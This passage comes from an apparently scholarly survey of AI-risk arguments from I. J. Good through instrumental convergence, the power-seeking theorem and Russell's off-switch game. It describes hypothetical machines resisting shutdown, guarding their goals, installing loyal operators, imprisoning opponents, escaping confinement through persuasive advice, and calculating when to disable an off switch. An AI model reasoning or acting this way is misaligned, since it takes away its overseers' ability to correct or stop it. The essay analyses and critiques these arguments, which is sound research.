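The second step is the strongest. Newton's brain was built on the same plan as everyone else's, so the difference between a genius and an ordinary person is probably small beside the difference between either and a lizard. If a technology could reach the ordinary human level, there would be no obvious reason for progress to stop there. The step from the lizard to the baby is weaker, because the million years cover only the last part of it. The ancestors of lizards and humans diverged roughly 300 million years ago. That is still less than a tenth of the history of life,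 so most of Good's point holds, but evolutionary time is a poor guide to engineering difficulty. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce animals that walk well and almost no time to produce one that plays chess, and engineers found chess much easier than walking.

Good himself gave reasons for doubt. Machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case machines would be "merely fantastically useful" for finding information, translating and writing uninspired poetry. A brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as firms and countries can grow too large. Still, he thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. One of the book's editors added in brackets that even a very good artificial intelligence might take a long time to solve some problems, such as those in psychical research. The point holds for any field where progress depends on evidence rather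 than on thought.

The 1962 paper is cheerful about politics. Good wanted there eventually to be only one such "oracle", controlled by the United Nations, so that machines would not come into conflict. He wrote "Oracles of the world unite!" and suggested that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would presumably meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves into a single machine.

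### The argument of 1965

The version that everyone quotes takes up three sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), most of which is about how brains store meaning. Set out in steps, with the fourth supplied because Good left it to the reader, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
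2. The design of machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. There would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows neatly from Good's definition of the machine as better than every human designer, but that definition leaves open whether people could build it. Good also compared the machine with any one person, though whole industries design computers. A machine somewhat better than the best engineer might achieve less than ten thousand engineers working together, unless copies of it were cheap. Good's "unquestionably" was too strong for the fourth step, which assumes that the difficulty of designing the next machine does not grow faster than the designers' ability. Researchers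 have since published many growth models in the dispute over that assumption.

A machine that could design a better one might still choose not to. Good mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could instead improve itself gradually, "by acquiring new equipment". The concern for survival that made the machine refuse would then give it a reason to grow.

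Good also answered an objection from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of only average intelligence would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for double the price. An author named Carter had put the value to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes at £100,000 million or more, and Good proposed to value the ultraintelligent machine at a million times that, a "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make it redundant.

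He found it curious that people so seldom made the point about self-design outside science fiction. The general fear was common enough. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck 1964), a feature in *Fortune* that October, began with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster, though neither of them designs anything.

Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. He was more accurate about how it would work, expecting a very large artificial neural network that learned by positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does.

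### The two conditions

People often quote only the claim in Good's 1965 paper that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humanity need ever make. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that they leave out two statements that change the claim's meaning.

Good's paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He hardly argues for this claim, saying only that such machines might solve the problems they themselves created "in addition to those that have been created by microbes and men". Barrat connects the line with the Cold War and with Good's experience of machines that had helped to save Britain. Good thought the machine might make people redundant, but he urged them to build it soon because he thought waiting was dangerous too.

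Good's claim that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He does not assume that people will know how to control the machine, so it will have to explain this to them. But people could trust its advice on this subject only if it were already under control in the sense that matters. The proposal could still work for a machine that was docile at first and might not stay so, since people could ask for the safeguards early, but it would not help with a machine that was only pretending to be docile.

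Barrat says that Good changed his mind about survival, citing a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998 when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, but Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant for many years, gave Barrat a copy after Good's death. In it Good, writing in the third person, quotes his opening line and says he now suspects that "survival" should read "extinction". He writes that international competition means we cannot prevent the machines from taking over, and that "he thinks we are lemmings".

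Barrat is the only source for this, though a fairly good one, because he prints the passage and names the person who kept it. The word "suspects" makes it less than a firm conclusion. Good's view also changed less than Barrat suggests. Barrat had always counted Good among the optimists, and he dates the idea of the intelligence explosion to the talks of 1962, but Good's IBM lecture of 1958 had already named extermination as one of two possible outcomes. By 1998 Good's opinion of people had changed, and he no longer believed that rival countries would take the care that his argument had always required.

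### The trouble with a power switch

*Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) repeated the prediction of an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. Good hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. The paper also discussed standing ready to cut the power, a remedy that Turing had mentioned and that occurs to almost everyone.

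In an answer that Muehlhauser reproduces, Good wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs and advising that they be paid well. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the machine's "motivation", just as they should with politicians.

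Wiener had worried that people would not know when to use the switch. In Good's story they may know, but the switch is guarded by the machine's supporters. The machine at first gets its way through recommendations that sound reasonable, and it needs no force until those supporters are in place. This was the best support yet for premise 4, about overriding humans. The story assumes that people habitually take the machine's advice about who should guard the switch, and a rule against that would be easy to write, though perhaps hard to keep. It also assumes that the machine would try to stay on. Good gave no reason why it would, and for three decades hardly anyone else tried to give one.

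In the same paper Good asked what a world of machines alone would be like. If machines cannot be conscious, it would be a "zombie world", complex and busy, with nobody there to find it interesting. George Eliot had imagined much the same in 1879. Good gave such a world a value of zero and judged it better than many human societies, in which most people had lived in misery while a few lived in pomp. This judgment applies to unusually bad societies. A decent society would score above zero on his scale, so replacing it with a zombie world would be a loss.

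### Cade and the rivalry of states

Good had imagined the American and Russian machines cooperating. In 1966 the British writer Maxwell Cade described a rivalry that would end with machines in charge, whether or not they wanted to be. Muehlhauser quotes the passage at length.

Cade argued that building a machine with superhuman powers of thought would take a major national effort, so a government that had paid for one would want to make full use of it by applying it to major questions of policy. Limiting the information the machine received would lead to worse decisions, but setting no limit would surrender the nation to the machine's judgement. Some nation was still bound to try, he thought, because any major nation led by a superior, unemotional intelligence would quickly rise to world domination. The rest would have to install "mechanical ministers" of their own or submit to countries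 that had done so. Cade expected the process to end in a single supreme authority over the whole Earth.

In this account each government hands its decisions to the machine because it fears the other governments, so the machine has no need to seize anything, and premise 4 comes true while depending very little on premise 3. Cade applied to states the argument Butler had made about buyers of steam engines. The weakness is how much he assumed about the advantage of handing over decisions. A government might get most of the benefit by using the machine as an adviser and keeping the decisions itself, and it would then lose little by being cautious. It would lose a great deal only where speed or secrecy left no time to check the advice, as in the push-button war that Wiener had discussed. D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, published the same year and the source of the film about the AI that imprisons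 humanity, begins with the same rivalry between states.

### Moravec, Vinge and Joy

For the next two decades the argument developed mainly in fiction. In Muehlhauser's summary of Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a program spreads from computer to computer, learns to protect itself and gather resources, and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. The plot supplies the motive missing from Good's story of the power switch, but the novel doesn't argue that real programs would acquire it.

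The roboticist Hans Moravec accepted the whole scenario and welcomed it. In *Mind Children* (1988) he agreed that intelligent machines threaten our existence. He thought even machines "merely as clever as human beings" would have enormous advantages in any competition, so they could win without an intelligence explosion. He still wanted to hurry because, he argued, some other disaster is certain sooner or later, such as a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expansion of the sun. A bigger and more competent culture detects such dangers earlier and deals with them better, and one that grows fast enough has some chance of lasting forever.

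This resembles Good's opening line of 1965, but Good was concerned with the survival of the human race, while Moravec meant the survival of a culture that machines would carry on. He regarded the machines as humanity's children, entitled to inherit. Anyone who cares whether there are people in the future will think his argument saves the wrong thing. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human understanding, especially in mathematics, is not computation, so no computer could have it simply by running the right program. This contradicts premise 1 for the machines Moravec had in mind. But it would protect humanity only if machines needed that understanding to outcompete people, and Penrose's argument does not establish that they do.

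Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name, the singularity. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, took the word from von Neumann, who had spoken of progress approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Vinge thought that von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. He himself considered greater-than-human intelligence essential to the singularity, because prediction fails when the actors are cleverer than the person predicting. He expected the means to create such intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it was created before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Good's definition, including its condition about docility, but objected that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence of his own idea, which was that such a machine would no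 more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge's main addition to the argument was his case that confining a superintelligent AI would fail. He compared the AI to a person locked in a house, with limited access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free. At that ratio, the prisoner can put a year of thought into a message in about half a minute of the masters' time. But however fast the prisoner thinks, the masters can take a month over every reply, consult one another, or ignore the advice. Vinge's case is strongest if they need the advice quickly, as they would under competition. He thought governments would continue developing AI even if they all understood and feared the threat, since a country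 that forbade the research would only ensure that someone else succeeded first.

The economist Robin Hanson, who organised a published discussion of Vinge's idea in 1998, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. He argued that people usually make the easy improvements first, so each gain in intelligence might be harder to find than the one before.

Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems who had spent his career making computers more powerful, drew the opposite practical conclusion from Moravec. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, he expected that by 2030 people would be building machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day, perhaps enough for a robot species that could copy itself. He grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, arguing that the products of all three might reproduce, unlike a bomb,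 which explodes once, and that small groups could make them without rare materials or large factories. He also repeated the argument that people might drift into such dependence on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. He had read it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and was dismayed to find that it came from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. *Erewhon* contains the same argument and the same remedy, relinquishment. Joy called on the world to give up the most dangerous research, with inspections like those for weapons and an oath for scientists.

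Joy's proposal drew more criticism than his forecast. Kurzweil accepted much of the danger but replied that a broad ban would take something close to a totalitarian state to enforce, and would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would continue it. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how people take up new technologies, thought Joy had neglected how society would respond to the machines. They pointed out that protest, courts, markets and regulators had already slowed nuclear power and genetically modified food, without anyone planning it. But in both cases the public could see what it was objecting to and had years to object. Good's intelligence explosion, if it came, might not allow that much time.

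## Why a machine might pursue goals against its makers, in arguments since 2001

Since 2001 several writers have proposed a motive for a machine to act against its makers that requires no human emotion. They argue that whatever a machine's goal is, it will usually get further if it keeps running, keeps the goal and gathers resources, and that people may suffer because they are in the way. Earlier, I. J. Good imagined a machine that had its opponents imprisoned so that nobody could cut its power, but he did not explain why it would try to stay on. Karel Čapek's robots acted out of resentment, but only after a scientist had altered them.

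### From rebellion to indifference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) that a machine would not resent its makers unless someone built resentment into it. He reasoned that people dislike taking orders because their ancestors competed for rank in small groups, and a machine has no such ancestors. He thought the danger came from mistakes in the goals that designers gave the machine, and that designers could avoid those mistakes.

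In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that nobody should assume an AI would share human affections, because human minds are a tiny part of the range of possible minds. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had suggested in 2001 that machines could learn to recognise happiness in human faces and take it as their reward. Yudkowsky asked whether a powerful enough machine would then fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiles. He wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves people, but that they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else", a line the philosopher Gallow quotes in *Instrumental Divergence*.

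This changed the scenario from domination by hostile machines to domination by indifferent ones. It also made the scenario harder to dismiss, since the standard reply to Čapek, that machines have no feelings, now supports the worry. But the map of possible minds gives little indication of where a particular machine will fall. Yudkowsky was thinking of minds that programmers would build from scratch, whereas today's language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and may start much closer to human minds.

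### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. A very intelligent machine might therefore never come to see making paperclips forever as pointless. Bostrom pictured intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, where an agent's position on one does not determine its position on the other.

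Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A program that can search for the plan that makes the most paperclips can search in the same way for the plan that calculates the most digits of pi or completes a count of the sand grains on Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

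Some philosophers think that anyone who fully understood morality would be moved to act on it. David Hume denied this, holding that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire. If Hume was right, the thesis is easier to defend. Bostrom argues that it holds even if Hume was wrong, because an overriding desire could outweigh any motivation that came from moral beliefs. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner, and a machine's power would come from its ability to plan.

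The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then arguing as if they had shown that dangerous goals are likely. Bostrom's paper distinguishes the two claims in a footnote, but it also says that a machine with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That is a claim about likelihood, and it needs evidence about how developers produce goals in machines.

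In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) reviews two ways training can go wrong. First, developers can reward the wrong thing. One program, rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head so it could not see any. Second, a program can learn a goal that fits its training but fails elsewhere. Another program, trained to open chests with keys, learned to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

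Thorstad accepts that such errors will continue but doubts that they will be large enough to matter. A machine that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, meaning that its goals differed from the ones people wanted, but it would be unlikely to overthrow anyone. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which refused on moral grounds. This is good evidence that a language model doesn't take instructions as literally as the bottle factory that Norbert Wiener described. It is weaker evidence about what such a model would do with real power, because a model can describe the right action without being inclined to take it. Researchers have since tested what trained models do, as a later section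 describes.

### Goals that almost any machine would share

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the first systematic account of how harmless-looking goals could lead to harmful behaviour. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he described several tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", including self-improvement, self-protection and the acquisition of resources. His main example was a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), an extract on Omohundro's website, explains that the robot needs computing power and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it will develop subgoals of getting both.

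Critics replied that a chess program has no such goals. According to Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, a program's goals have no meaning outside the options its programmers defined. A chess program can only choose among legal moves, and buying a book is not one of them. This is true of chess programs, including superhuman ones, but not of a machine that has a general model of the world and can send messages, spend money and run other programs, because its options already include buying the book.

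Bostrom turned Omohundro's idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some instrumental goals would help achieve a wide range of final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People have no drive to file their tax returns, but most file because trouble with the tax office would interfere with nearly everything else they want. His paper derives five such instrumental goals. A machine whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips illustrates each of them.

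A machine built to make paperclips can make more of them if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it places no value on its own existence and fears nothing. That reason is weak if the machine will soon complete its goal. Gallow gives the example of a machine that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Securing its own future would just delay the milk. Software can also protect itself by making copies, so that losing any one copy matters less.

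A machine built to make paperclips would resist if its makers tried to change its goal to protecting ecosystems. It would judge the change by its current goal and predict that it would make fewer paperclips. Bostrom thinks keeping its goal is in one sense more basic to a machine than survival, because a program that can move between computers may not care which copy of itself continues, as long as that copy has the same goal. However, a machine might give itself a new final goal of keeping its promises, so that others would trust it enough to trade with it.

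An AI built to make paperclips would benefit from better reasoning, because better decisions would let it make more paperclips. But thinking takes time and resources, and an agent with reliable advisers or a simple task may not need much of it. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. Bostrom expects the incentive for cognitive enhancement to be strongest for a machine that could become the first superintelligence and gain a decisive strategic advantage.

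Better technology would let the machine make more paperclips from the same steel. The machine would weigh that gain against the resources needed to develop the technology. Technology that helps one agent can also hurt another, as mechanical looms hurt handloom weavers.

A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible could make more of them with more matter and energy. Bostrom argues that even a machine with modest aims might always have a use for more resources. If it cared only about one small region of space, it could still use distant matter to build defences around that region and computers to plan for it. If its goal were to make exactly 32 paperclips, it could make them and then count them again to be a little surer that there are 32. It could keep building better instruments and recounting for as long as no other action served the goal better.

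The 32-paperclip example shows how much a machine's behavior depends on the details of its goal. Bostrom's machine keeps checking only because its goal gives no weight to anything that checking uses up. If its designers gave it even a slight preference for using less electricity, it would stop after a few counts. They would still have to define that preference so that the machine couldn't satisfy it in an unwelcome way, such as by drawing power from an unmetered source.

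In this argument, humans are both possible threats to the machine and physical material it could use. Bostrom grants that it might treat people well as long as that best served its goals. If it calculated that destroying humanity would produce more paperclips than cooperating, its behaviour would change at once. Samuel Butler's machines were kind for much the same reason, because they needed people to look after them.

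### Whether it would reconsider

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for existential risk from AI depends on using "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the case to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Escaping human control would take general intelligence, the broad kind that humans have, but the second premise is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If the premises use the word in different senses, the conclusion does not follow.

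Müller and Cannon use an army to illustrate the difference between two kinds of intelligence. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while a general has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. People who worry about superintelligent AI argue that a machine built to win at Go, a board game, would realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can widen its view this far would stop before asking whether winning at Go is worth a human life. People ask such questions about their own goals, and sometimes change those goals.

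The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it could judge other goals only by the one it already has. A paperclip maximiser would compare goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and would nearly always keep its own. It could understand that killing people breaks the Ten Commandments without having any reason to care about the commandments.

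Häggström describes a case in which reflection would change the goal. A stronger machine captures the paperclip maximiser and threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the stronger machine will build and maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser rewrites its own goal because doing so will now result in the most paperclips.

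He also concedes that his reply would fail if three disputed claims in ethics were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that discovering them compels an agent to obey. Even then, humanity might not be safe, because if the only moral requirement were to maximise pleasure, the machine would have a moral reason to turn human bodies into something that felt more pleasure per kilogram.

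Häggström successfully answers the charge that the argument changes the meaning of a word. His reply is weaker for actual machines, because it assumes that a machine judges everything by a single settled final goal. He admits some circularity here. When a biologist asked him why the paperclip maximiser could not come to see that ecosystems matter more, he answered that a machine that did so had never really been a paperclip maximiser. People loosely hold many conflicting goals, and reflection often changes how they balance them. A machine with goals of that sort might change too, though not necessarily for the better.

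Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. It requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, and an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it never neglects a goal it has at the time. A defender of convergence can accept this and still expect a machine to resist having its goals changed. Before the change, a paperclip-making machine that chooses actions by their expected results will predict that the change would lead to fewer paperclips, and will try to prevent it. This expectation assumes that the machine chooses actions this way, which depends on its design and does not follow from its intelligence.

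### The power-seeking theorem

Bostrom and Omohundro argued from examples, and critics suspected that the examples reflected human ambitions. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, looked for a proof that did not depend on intuitions about what goals machines would pursue.

In a simple example, a machine can press one of two buttons. One shuts it down permanently, and the other keeps it on and lets it choose among three outcomes. Because the machine's goal is unknown, the reward for each of the four outcomes, including shutdown, is drawn independently from the same distribution. Ignoring ties, each outcome has a one-in-four chance of being the best. Three of the four require staying on, so staying on is the best choice three times in four. If staying on let the machine choose among 999 outcomes, it would be the best choice 999 times in 1,000.

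The theorem does not require rewards to be drawn at random. If a machine receives a reward of 10 for shutdown and 3, 2 and 1 for the three outcomes that require staying on, it does best by being shut down. But the same four numbers can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the 10 goes to an outcome that requires staying on. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" goals favour an action, they mean that the action is best in most such arrangements, whichever numbers one starts with.

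They define the power of a position as the average, over many possible goals, of how well an agent could do from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the position, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. V\*(s) is the total reward from the best course of action starting at s, and R(s) is the reward for being at s, which the formula leaves out because the agent is already there. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, being shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. Being able to move to any of three outcomes and stay there has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

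Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. They keep the rules of movement but discard the usual score. Suppose going left means immediate death, while other directions lead to thousands of possible futures. For most ways of assigning rewards, a player who maximises average reward over the long run will not go left, though hardly any of those rewards resemble the real score.

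The theorem assumes that the world has finitely many states, that the machine always knows which one it is in, and that it acts optimally. The machine's goal consists of rewards attached to states. The result about shutdown concerns a machine that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so a machine that values early rewards more might behave differently. Above all, the count gives equal weight to every way of rearranging the rewards. The paper notes that developers do not pick goals this way, since they usually try to specify good ones. It conjectures, but does not prove, that far-sighted machines would gather resources at the expense of others.

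Thorstad's best objection is to the counting of outcomes. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the machine counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland has nine states in the small case, it contains nine of the twelve outcomes, so by the same reasoning the machine should enter it three times in four. If that is right, developers have an easy way to make machines harmless. But if it is wrong because any sensible machine would regard the nine states as much the same, then counting outcomes is a poor guide to what machines will do, including how they will respond to shutdown.

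A defender's best answer is to consider only the goals that people actually give to machines, such as selling goods, writing software or finding drugs, instead of counting all possible goals. Everything in Dreamland is about as useless for these purposes as being switched off, while staying on in the real world makes a great difference. The conclusion about shutdown then holds for many practical goals, but only by assuming something about the machine's goals, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

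### What random desires would lead to

Gallow tests Bostrom's list in another way. He grants that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, has desires, and supposes that they are random. Each complete way the world could go gets a score for how much Sia would like it, and the scores are independent of one another and spread evenly around the same average. He asks which choices would be rational for Sia.

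Sia's desires are unknown, so in a single decision between two acts, such as seizing a power station or leaving it alone, she is equally likely to prefer either one. Bostrom might say that the power station would be useful to her. But Sia may also care about how she gets what she wants, and she may prefer not to interrupt her calculation of pi to seize anything.

Gallow does find three biases. When Sia has at least three options, she leans towards acts whose results are more certain. In a series of decisions, she leans towards choices that give her more choices later, which agrees with the case of the two buttons. She also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she will end up with outcome A if she changes them, but can choose between A and B if she keeps them. If she also cares about whether her desires change, there are three possible results: she changes them and gets A, keeps them and gets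 A, or keeps them and gets B. Two of the three involve keeping her desires, so she will keep them two times in three.

He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. The lack of a bias towards survival is surprising because Sia prefers to have choices, and he explains it with a game of Russian roulette. In each round, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or pull the trigger with a one-in-six risk of death and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Most of her available plans begin with pulling the trigger, so if she chooses among whole plans, she will probably pull it. Her bias towards the chance of more choices can therefore lead her to risk her life.

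Gallow concludes that Bostrom's thesis contains "some grains of truth" but cannot show that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence. He adds that being more likely to do something is different from being likely to do it. If someone asks you to pick a number up to a billion, you are more likely to say 500 million than 456,034, but you probably won't say either.

Gallow's results refute the claim that convergence follows from rationality alone. They are less reassuring about machines that developers build for a purpose, because nobody will train a machine to have random desires about the entire history of the universe. Gallow says at the start that training might make a machine want to do its task, but he sets the point aside. If training does this, the machine's desires will be much more orderly than Sia's random ones. A machine that wants to run a profitable company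 will usually want money and want to stay switched on.

### From useful to catastrophic

An agent could want money without trying to take over the world. In his definition, Bostrom infers that agents will probably pursue some things because those things would be useful for most goals. Gallow objects that being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. Thorstad makes a similar point about robbing a bank. He would find the money useful, but he wouldn't do it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people and the rule of law.

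Thorstad adds that the argument for catastrophe requires a still stronger claim, that machines would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want some money without wanting to rule the Earth. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that the argument also needs an account of what it means for an act to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the two leading accounts supports its conclusion.

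The usual reply to Thorstad is that people hold back from seeking power because they have other values, and because they would probably fail and go to prison. This works for the paperclip maximiser, but only because that machine has no other values. A machine that cared about paperclips and also, quite strongly, about not harming people would have the same instrumental reasons to seek power and would usually not act on them. The danger therefore arises when power is useful to a machine whose values have a serious gap, and instrumental convergence shows only that power would be useful.

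The other half of the reply, about failure and punishment, has more force as machines become more capable. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal. But the idea may not predict much, because we often cannot say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it ultimately wants. Tarsney finds it more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This makes sense because control of nearly everything would serve almost any goal, whereas the usefulness of a law degree or a fishing boat depends on what the agent wants.

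Gallow anticipates the suggestion that seeking power would have fewer drawbacks for a superintelligence. He argues that a drawback is something an agent dislikes, so the suggestion already assumes something about the superintelligence's desires. He is right about drawbacks such as guilt or boredom, but the risk of failing falls as ability rises, whatever the agent wants. The remaining risk would depend on how well humans could resist, which is the subject of a later section.

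### Many services instead of one agent

All these arguments concern an agent that has lasting goals and acts on them. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could have the benefits of superintelligence without building such an agent. He proposed a large collection of AI services. Each would do a particular kind of task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources, and then stop.

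Drexler also applied this to self-improvement. One service could propose designs for new AI systems, another could prepare training data and a third could test the results, while people decided what to build and release. AI would improve faster and faster, although no single machine was improving itself or had any stake in the outcome. For a large project such as a new city, some services would suggest plans, others would look for flaws in them, and people would choose. A service can be extremely good at planning without having the goal of carrying out the plan.

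Drexler accepts that machines can exceed human ability and that AI development can speed itself up, but he denies that the resulting AI has to direct itself. He shows that this position is coherent, which is enough to refute the claim that a highly intelligent system must be an agent.

The world might not settle on such an arrangement. Waiting for people to approve each step is slow, so a company that lets its machine act without approval may beat one that doesn't. Plans also often have to change when something unexpected happens, so customers will pay for a system that can carry out a plan as well as write it. Drexler did not deny that people could build agents, and he thought powerful services would help keep dangerous ones in check. Since he wrote, AI companies have put general-purpose models to work as agents on long tasks, so his proposal now looks better as advice than as a forecast,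 though many of those agents still work on bounded tasks and then stop, as he recommended. A set of services that manages a business for years, each passing its results to the next, might pursue profit as steadily as a single agent would, even if no part of it had that goal.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

Stuart Russell accepts that a machine with a fixed goal would resist being switched off. Müller and Cannon quote his remark that a machine told to fetch coffee will realise that "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes replacing the fixed goal with the aim of satisfying human preferences. The machine would begin uncertain what those preferences are and would learn about them from what people do. Russell's colleague Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others had worked out the mathematics of this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Yudkowsky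 had suggested something similar in 2001, with a machine that treated its programmers' statements about its goal as evidence about the goal.

Suppose the machine assigns an action a 0.8 probability of being worth +10 to the people it serves and a 0.2 probability of being worth −20. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human who knows the true value decide whether to switch the machine off.

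| Choice | If the action is good (0.8) | If the action is bad (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | +10 | 0 | 8 + 0 = 8 |

For the machine, letting the human decide is worth twice as much as acting alone. The human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the machine avoids a loss of 20 that it would otherwise suffer one time in five. The machine therefore has an incentive to leave the off switch working without being forced to, because the human's decision indicates whether the action is good.

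The advantage here is 4. In general, it equals the probability that the action is bad multiplied by the harm it would do. It shrinks as the machine becomes more confident that the action is good, and disappears when the machine is certain. It also disappears if consulting the human reduces the payoff by 4 or more, perhaps because the decision is urgent.

Human mistakes also make deferring less valuable. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, then deferring is worth 8 − 12e. At an error rate of one in three, deferring is worth 4, the same as acting alone. A confident machine would tolerate much less error. If it were 99% sure that the action was good, acting at once would be worth 9.7, while deferring to someone who was wrong 5% of the time would be worth about 9.4. The machine would then have a reason to disable the switch.

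Critics including Yudkowsky have concluded that Russell's proposal works only for a while. As the machine observes people, it becomes surer of what they want, and eventually it has nothing more to learn from being corrected. Russell can answer that human preferences are complicated and keep changing, so some uncertainty will always remain. He can also answer that if the machine does know what people want, they lose little when it stops asking.

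That answer assumes that the machine's confidence is justified. To learn preferences from behaviour, the machine needs a model of how the two are connected, and people often act against their wishes because they are tired, misinformed or addicted. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey showed that if the programmers get part of the machine's model wrong, it can become confident of something false and ignore an order to shut down. For example, a machine that treated every cigarette smoked as proof that the smoker wanted to smoke could become so certain of this that it kept buying cigarettes after the smoker asked it to stop.

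## Whether self-improvement would carry machines far past human ability

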